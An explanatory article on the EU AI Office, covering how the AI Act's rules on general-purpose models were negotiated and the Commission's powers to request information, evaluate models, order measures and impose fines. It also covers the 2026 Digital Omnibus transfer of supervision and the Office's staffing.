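# The EU AI Office as a precedent for supranational oversight of general-purpose AI models

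## What the AI Office is and where it came from

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It enforces part of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers of these models, evaluate the models and, through the Commission, fine developers that break the rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Office is also responsible for helping Europeans build and adopt AI.

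### The institutions and the terms

The European Union (EU) consists of 27 countries that have handed some of their lawmaking to shared institutions. Most EU laws are passed jointly by the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the country in the chair, called the Presidency, negotiates with Parliament on behalf of the others. EU law can bind companies directly, without each government's consent to each decision. This makes the EU supranational, unlike most international organisations, which are intergovernmental and act only through their members.

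The Commission is the EU's executive. It drafts laws for Parliament and the Council to amend, and runs EU spending programmes. In a few fields, chiefly competition law, it also investigates and fines companies itself. National authorities mostly handle enforcement in other fields. Commission officials work in directorates-general, which are roughly its ministries. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) is responsible for digital policy.

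The AI Act is a regulation, an EU law that takes effect in the same words in every member state. Most of it concerns what people use AI for. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans social scoring, places heavy duties on software that ranks job applicants, and places few or no duties on most everyday uses.

General-purpose models fit badly into that scheme because they have no single use to classify. *Article 3* of the Act, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The provider is whoever develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or for free. Placing a model on the market means making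 it available in the EU for the first time.

Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added, according to *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For example, the trained network that produces a chatbot's answers is a model, while the chatbot that people open in a browser is a system. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have an interface. A company that builds its own model into its own product has to meet the duties for both models and systems, since the law treats the model as on the market once the product is. The rules do not cover models still in research or prototyping. They also exempt models that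 a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to what it offers others and do not affect people's rights, though under the recital the most capable models should remain subject to their duties in every case.

The distinction decides who does the supervising. As a general rule, national authorities watch over systems and the Commission watches over models.

### How models entered the AI Act

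The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained nothing on general-purpose AI. The Council began to fill this gap before the release of ChatGPT, which is often given the credit. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) trace the first calls for rules to August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the Council Presidency, responded with an article that left general-purpose AI largely outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act already covered. France reversed this during its Presidency and proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be put to high-risk uses. The Czech Presidency went further and proposed the full set of high-risk duties. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 (European Sources Online chronology), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

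All these drafts dealt with AI systems. Rules on the models themselves came only after ChatGPT, whose popularity (an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023) took EU lawmakers by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June 2023 Parliament adopted a text with a new article on "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. The article put duties on the developers of these models regardless of how the models would be used. The paper cites Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of the members of Parliament involved, for the reasoning that a problem such as language bias is best dealt with early in development, before anyone knows which products will inherit it.

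Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text, in three-way talks called trilogues. By late October 2023 they seemed close. Parliament had given up on equal rules for every foundation model and accepted tiers, with heavier duties for the most powerful models, nearly all of which came from outside Europe. A Spanish draft of 5 November would have required every developer to provide technical documentation and prove compliance with copyright law. Developers of top-tier models would also have had to assess systemic risks.

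Days later the compromise broke down. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the Presidency to withdraw the approach at a technical meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ on the date), and that Parliament's representatives walked out. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper with their alternative. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes the paper's call for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, and according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, penalties could follow only after repeated breaches of the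 code.

Their motive was partly industrial. Kohn and van Neerven point to the AI developers Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which feared that binding rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to be among the leaders in AI.

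The two sides also disagreed on principle, and this disagreement was central to the dispute. The three governments held that the risk lies in how people use AI. On their view, a model that summarises text is harmless until someone uses it to screen asylum claims, for example, so the law should regulate whoever does the screening. Parliament answered that many dangers arise earlier, because a flaw in one model passes into every product built on it, and the small firm at the end of the chain can neither see the flaw nor fix it. Both views are right about some risks. The applications-only view is weakest for a model that can do serious harm in any user's hands, because regulators then have no particular application to police.

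In their joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed a European body for AI governance that would draw up guidelines and could check how developers used their model cards. They objected to binding duties backed by fines much more than to oversight at EU level.

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers, softened the duties and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". It also introduced codes of practice, with no mention of penalties. Nine days later the Spanish Presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a fuller text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this draft the duties were compulsory, and a developer could prove compliance by following a code of practice or by showing the Commission some other adequate means. The draft set the threshold for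 the most capable models at 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training. The final Act sets it at 10^25.

In the same note, the Presidency briefly set out the official case for central enforcement. National market surveillance would continue for AI systems, but the new rules on models "would require a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". The Presidency therefore proposed an AI Office with close ties to the scientific community, hosted inside the Commission to make the most effective use of resources. The Presidency did not explain in that passage why models needed a central supervisor and systems did not.

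There were practical reasons to enforce the rules centrally. A model is the same in every member state, only a handful of companies make the most capable ones, and 27 national authorities would have had to compete for the few people able to test them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was also a discouraging example. It too is a regulation with a single text, but national authorities enforce it, and Christoph points to the slow and inconsistent results. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) reports that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, pressed hard throughout the talks for a European AI agency or office.

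It probably mattered just as much that the governments gave up little. No national authority yet had a mandate over general-purpose models as such, and a power that no state has begun to exercise is much easier to delegate than one a ministry already holds. National supervision of AI systems stayed in place. The Presidency's draft also gave more tasks to the AI Board, where each member state has a representative and the Commission has no vote.

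Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* credits the tiered approach with breaking the deadlock. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France and Germany were still arguing for looser requirements in some areas, including the most powerful models, in the weeks before the ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament passed the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

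### The founding decision

By then the Office already existed. The European Commission had set it up through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February, before Parliament had voted on the law that the Office was to enforce. The Commission's stated reason was that preparation had to start as soon as possible.

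The decision made the Office "part of the administrative structure" of DG CONNECT, subject to that directorate-general's annual management plan, so it is not an EU agency with its own legal existence. The AI Act accordingly defines "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Officials in the Office investigate, evaluate models and help to prepare decisions, but the Commission takes those decisions, including any decision to fine a company.

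The AI Office began as a restructuring of an existing Commission unit (Kroet, 2024), which Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) identified as DG CONNECT's former Department A. The Commission announced the Office's structure on 29 May 2024 and put Lucilla Sioli, until then its director for AI and digital industry, in charge. Initially, the Office's officials came from posts within the directorate-general, and its operating money came from the AI portion of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology.

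This origin helps to explain the Office's double mandate. The founding decision gave it regulatory tasks, such as developing tests for very large models, monitoring unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches. It also gave the Office the job of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, working with start-ups and contributing to Europe's competitiveness and growth. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units as of 2026. Two of them, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", appear from their names to deal with enforcement. The other four cover research excellence and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and health. IHI's *Lucilla SIOLI* lists Sioli's responsibilities, which include the AI Act, the Commission's plans for AI adoption and the coordination of its AI research.

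The Office's daily work also combines the two jobs. It provides the secretariat for the AI Board. At the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, members heard from a special envoy on getting industry to adopt AI and reviewed new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*.

There is a fair case for having one office both supervise AI developers and support them. Testing models and funding them require much the same technical knowledge, which is scarce in public administration, and a regulator that works with developers every week may notice things that a more distant one would miss. The conflict between the two roles is sharpest with European companies. Mistral's concerns helped turn the French government against binding rules in 2023, and the Office now supervises Mistral while also being instructed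 to help companies like it. The Office's structure alone is not enough to tell whether this has softened enforcement.

### The international network

The Office also represents the EU in a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Ten members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The British government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

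The network has no authority over developers. Its founding statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, commits members to promoting "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance", each within its own mandate. Together they develop methods, and in July 2026 they completed a first guidance document on good evaluation practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents.

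The AI Office's binding powers strictly belong to the Commission, and calling the Office the only member with such powers would be a claim about nine other legal systems. France is the easiest of the nine to assess, because the AI Act gives the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission, so the French evaluation institute cannot enforce those rules. Canada's institute sits inside a government ministry, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Such an institute is hard to compare with the AI Office, because it may have no powers while its ministry has some, and the Office is itself a department of the institution that holds the powers. For the remaining members, the answer depends on domestic laws that governments are still writing.

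The AI Office, which holds the EU's seat, is part of the European Commission. The Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to hand over information and submit to evaluation, and can fine them if they refuse, under a law with provisions written for such models. In November 2023, the Spanish Presidency expected this to make the Office the first of its kind in the world.

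## The powers the AI Act gives to Brussels

For most general-purpose models, the Commission mainly enforces documentation duties. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this to the AI Office on request. Providers must give the companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise works whose owners have opted out of data mining. They must also publish a summary of the training content, using the Office's template. In WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to check that these documents are complete and consistent with one another before the Office asks for them.

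Open-source developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) under a free licence need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with a similar exception for open-source models. The representative gives the Commission a contact within its reach, which is useful because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

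Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models could create in the EU, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against intrusion. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, grave harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

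Neither article sets a level of risk above which a model is illegal or requires approval before release. The provider assesses its own model, and the Commission can then review that assessment. The articles leave much to interpretation. For example, a duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity is hard to enforce until someone defines "adequate", and the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 exists largely to settle such questions.

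### Which models carry the heavier duties

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

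Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold.

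Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the provider itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. A company that plans its training runs months ahead may therefore have to notify before training is over. With the notification, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission assesses these arguments, and if it rejects them, the heavier duties apply.

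The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative, either because the provider failed to report it or because its capabilities or impact are equivalent even though it is below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. A provider can ask for a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the designation and only with new reasons.

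A provider knows a model's training compute before release and can hardly dispute the figure. Compute is less useful as a guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. Designating individual models addresses this problem but gives the Commission more discretion. The Commission may also change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within three months. Governments therefore have a say over the threshold through the Council, but not over which individual models fall above it.

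### How a case starts

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that suspects a breach by a model provider cannot open its own case under that chapter, but it can ask the Commission to act where this is necessary and proportionate to the regulator's own tasks.

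Article 89 lets the Office monitor providers on its own initiative, including whether they keep to a code of practice they have signed. It also gives downstream providers, which build products on another company's model, a right to complain about a breach. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the channel the Office has set up for them. These companies are well placed to notice missing documentation, though a small firm may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

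Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the Office, send the Office a qualified alert if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Sixty is the legal maximum. Most of the experts work in academia. The Commission names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, an AI policy specialist, as vice-chair. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about the monitoring of models, AI systems that improve themselves, and incidents in which developers lost control of models.

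*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets the rules on panel membership. Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with between one and three from each country so long as suitable candidates apply. This national spread helps governments see the panel as theirs. The membership rules also reduce the number of eligible experts, because many of the leading specialists work for the companies under supervision or live outside Europe.

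An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, or 31 of 60. The Office may first ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on its behalf, if the expert in charge has the support of a third of the members. The Office can refuse on grounds such as the protection of trade secrets, but it must give reasons. The rules do not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

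The panel is thus better protected from companies than from the Commission, which appoints the members, chooses the chair on their recommendation and helps to run the secretariat. Experts are paid only for tasks that the Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid. Even so, the Office would find it awkward to dismiss an alert from a majority of 60 named scientists, and that may give the panel more influence than its formal rights do. A provider cannot veto an alert, and these rules give it no right to answer before the panel votes, but it can respond when the Commission acts.

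### From questions to orders

The mildest formal power is the information request. *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask providers for the documents required by Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

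A provider that objects to an information request can argue that the Commission does not need the information to assess compliance. Article 94 also gives model providers the procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers. The authority must state the grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, give the provider at least ten working days to respond before adopting it. The provider can also go to court. EU courts hear challenges only to acts with binding effect, and an information request probably has such effect, since ignoring one can lead to a fine.

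The Office can also test a model. *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's text, permits an evaluation when a provider's information is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert. The Office must consult the AI Board first, but the governments on the Board cannot block the evaluation. The Commission may bring in independent experts, from the Scientific Panel or elsewhere, to do the testing.

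Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface ordinary software customers use to send queries to a model, and it shows an evaluator little more than those customers see. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation, goes much further. It has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, making it harder for the developer to learn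 which tests its model will face.

On paper this access is very deep. To obtain it, the Commission must adopt a formal decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the time limit, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. A provider can contest the decision in court on those grounds. It can also object in writing to an expert, for instance one who has recently worked for a competitor. The Commission considers an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. It can end an appointment because of a provider's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

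Orders come next. *Article 93*, in the same European Commission text, uses the polite word "request" here too, but refusal can again bring a fine. The Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

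This list omits Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to run safety tests. If a provider skips the tests, the Commission can fine it, but the clause on ordering compliance does not cover this duty. To order safety measures, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such precondition and applies wherever the step is "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore take a model off the market more easily than it could order the developer to test it properly. A court might read the provisions together and close this gap, but a provider could reasonably argue against that reading.

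Withdrawing a chatbot's model from the EU market would be a blunt measure. It would cut off every business that has built on the model, and if the weights were already public, copies would remain in circulation. The power is most useful for its influence on negotiations between the Commission and the provider.

The Act lets the Office negotiate with a provider through a structured dialogue before requesting information, access or measures. The provider has no right to insist on one. During a dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph likens this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without any finding that they broke the law.

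A settlement is attractive to a small office facing large companies because it can change a developer's behaviour in months, while a contested fine might take years. But a settlement does not establish what the law required, so the next provider learns less from the case. Enforcement is also less certain than it looks, because Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The procedural regulation does let the Commission reopen a case when a provider breaks its commitments.

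The Commission's procedural regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act contain no explicit power to do this. The Commission could defend it as an urgent use of its power to restrict a model under Article 93. A provider could reply that Parliament and the Council only authorised the Commission to set procedure and did not give it a new power. The first provider to receive such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court on that ground.

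### Fines and the courts

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, a fine for a model provider may reach 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The effect depends heavily on the size of the company:

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
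| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is higher, and the smaller the company, the larger the share of turnover it represents. For fines concerning AI systems, but not for those concerning models under Article 101, small and medium-sized companies face whichever limit is lower. Since July 2026, the same has applied for most breaches to "small mid-caps", the class of firms just above them. If the provider with €100 million in turnover belonged to that class, a comparable breach involving a system would cost it at most €3 million.

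It is also unclear how much the largest firms could be fined, because Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover without stating whether this includes a parent company. Christoph uses the turnover of all of Alphabet, Google's parent, and calculates a maximum fine of more than €9 billion. Fines in competition law are also based on the whole group's turnover, but a developer inside a large group would have a strong incentive to argue that only its own turnover counts.

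Under Article 101, a provider that fails to answer a request, gives false or misleading answers, or denies access to a model faces the same 3% cap as one that breaches the substantive duties. Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or denying access, but that figure comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information supplied to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows the Article 99(5) fine separately. For the provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million at 3% and would be €200 million at 1%. Because the higher cap applies, a company cannot limit its exposure by hiding a serious breach and paying a smaller fine for the concealment.

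All these figures are maximums. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice.

The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the unredacted file, on condition that they do not share its contents with their client. The Commission does not disclose its internal papers or its correspondence with national authorities. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative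 step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, which is extended while a court is considering the case.

The Commission investigates, brings the charge and sets the penalty, as it does in competition cases, so the main outside check is the courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Companies first go to its lower court, the General Court, and can appeal on points of law. For other decisions, such as an order to open a model to evaluation, the judges review legality and can annul the decision but cannot replace it with their own. Filing a case does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it, so a provider may have to hand over access while its challenge is pending.

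### What stayed with national authorities

The 2024 Act centralised enforcement narrowly, covering the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, were responsible for enforcing most of the rules on AI systems, including the bans, the requirements for high-risk uses and the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Member states also set their own penalties for breaches of those rules, within limits in the Act.

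If a Spanish bank builds a credit-scoring tool on an American developer's model, the Commission supervises the developer's duties for the model, while a Spanish authority supervises the bank's tool. If the tool discriminates, the cause could lie in the model or in what the bank built on it. A national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model may ask the Office to obtain it. Under Article 75, the Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. The arrangement works only if the national and EU levels cooperate, because neither has authority over both the model and the tool.

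A company such as OpenAI makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, and splitting their supervision between Brussels and 27 capitals would have made little sense. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), therefore gave the Office powers to "monitor and supervise" systems whose provider had also developed the model. It did not specify that those powers were exclusive, or what should happen if a national authority wanted to investigate the same chatbot.

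### The 2026 amendment

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act through a Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would amend several points of existing legislation together. Its main purpose was to delay the high-risk rules, because the technical standards companies needed and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. Governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Parliament voted for the compromise on 16 June (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

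The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It barely changed the duties of model providers or the Commission's powers over them.

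The Omnibus postponed rules that national authorities were to enforce and moved part of those authorities' work to Brussels. The AI Office is now "exclusively competent" for systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or by another company in the same corporate group. It also has exclusive competence over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, whoever made the underlying model. The Office supervises the companies that provide these systems, but it supervises companies that use them only if they belong to the provider's group. If an employer outside that group uses a chatbot to sort job applications, national authorities still supervise the employer, even when the Office supervises the chatbot's maker.

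The law excludes four areas from the Office's competence over systems that providers build on their own models:

- AI related to products with their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, toys and lifts;
- AI in critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

The Omnibus also set out the Office's powers to investigate systems, which are in several respects stronger than its powers over models. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from national police if the company resists. The Office can order a company to preserve documents. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with an investigation or an order. For a company with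 €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day. The law also explicitly allows the Office to punish a company for breaching a binding commitment.

The Office can inspect a company's premises for evidence about its chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power for the model underneath. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in passing but authorises only fines for model providers. The cap on fines for giving the Office misleading information is nevertheless higher for the model, at 3% of turnover, than for the chatbot, where Article 99(5) sets it at 1% or €7.5 million. The Office may be able to use evidence from chatbot inspections to enforce the rules on models, because the Omnibus limits such evidence to the purposes of the AI Act, which contains those rules. Inspections would still miss most of the evidence about frontier models if developers keep it in California,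 since the power covers only premises in the EU.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments that 21 governments made on the draft in late February 2026. Austria objected most strongly. It declared "strong opposition" to overriding national supervision and wanted national authorities to keep supervision of law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes, and of all prohibited practices. Its main argument was that whoever supervises police software can see into police work, so the supervisor must be independent of politics, and Austria did not think the AI Office could claim to be.

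Estonia questioned whether exclusive powers were compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. It wanted to limit the Office to cases with a cross-border element. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, urged caution about "further centralisation" until there had been time to assess the division of work under the Digital Services Act. It proposed that the Office should act on large platforms only if the authority in the company's home state had not.

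In its reply, Germany supported central supervision of AI in very large platforms and of systems from providers of models with systemic risk, and acknowledged that this could ease the load on national authorities. But it remained sceptical of going further, especially where an established regulator would lose its role, as in finance. Germany also objected that the draft assigned supervisors according to who had built the model, when the risk of the system should matter more. It warned that more and more systems would come under Brussels' supervision as general-purpose models spread.

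Two identical recruitment tools can now have different supervisors because one company trained its own model and the other licensed one. This is a good objection to the arrangement, but an authority that supervises both the product and the model can trace a fault from the product back to the model without asking another regulator for evidence. That helps a lot with chatbots and much less with specialised tools, where knowledge of the sector matters more than knowledge of the model.

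Other governments were easier to satisfy. The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep their powers over public benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Italy and the Czech Republic asked for a clearer definition of "undertaking", which determines which companies count as one group. Sweden backed several of the amendments but wanted a right to refuse requests for help that would overload its authorities. Spain did not object to the transfer itself but worried that the Commission would both certify high-risk systems before release and police them afterwards. The final law requires the Commission to leave the testing to notified bodies.

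The final exceptions include finance, policing, borders and courts, though in narrower terms than Austria had wanted. A comparison on Mondaq attributes these exceptions to the Council, along with the rule that the Office must get a judge's permission for an inspection where national law requires it. The judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. Governments also gained the right to notice before the Office withdraws a system from their market, and to an answer within four months when they ask it to investigate one. Estonia's cross-border test, Ireland's priority for the home authority and Austria's exemption for prohibited practices were left out.

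The 2026 transfer is better evidence that governments are willing to delegate than the original Act, which took little away from national authorities. In 2026 governments gave up a task that the law had already assigned, at least partly, to their own regulators. They did this where the companies were large, mostly foreign and active in every member state, and where many national authorities were not yet ready. They kept the areas closest to the state's own power and those with well-established regulators.

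The vote does not show that governments favoured central supervision, because the law that transferred these powers also contained a delay that many of them badly wanted. They had to finish before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August, and a government that disliked Article 75 could not reject it without putting the delay at risk. Much of the transferred authority has also yet to take effect. The rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, so until then the Office's authority over these systems mainly covers prohibited practices and transparency.

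## Staff and budget

In July 2026, days before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI Safety unit and 34 in Regulation and Compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The other 73, half of the Office, worked mainly on things other than enforcement.

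The AI Safety unit examines how the most advanced models deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Regulation and Compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) explains. Of the three other units EUbusiness describes, one funds research in AI and robotics, another works with foreign partners on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and the third encourages companies to adopt AI and supports start-ups.

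### Headcount

The Office took two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 Kroet reported that it would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted about 85 staff around the end of that year, only about 30 of them assigned to implementing the Act. The total passed 100 by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and 125 by September 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Commission set the target of 140 before proposing the Digital Omnibus, which added to the Office's tasks.

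Counts of the AI Safety unit alone vary slightly. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 on 28 July, two days before Soares published the official's figure of 38. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the unit at about 40 in late September. Rounding and ordinary turnover could explain these differences. The unit does not seem to have grown much, if at all, over the summer in which it received its powers.

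Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the campaign and research group SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is about the size of either unit alone. Politis counts 71 people in the two units combined, which is a fairer count of those who might work on a case, since imposing a fine takes lawyers as well as testers. Some of the 71 probably work on AI systems, so fewer are available for models.

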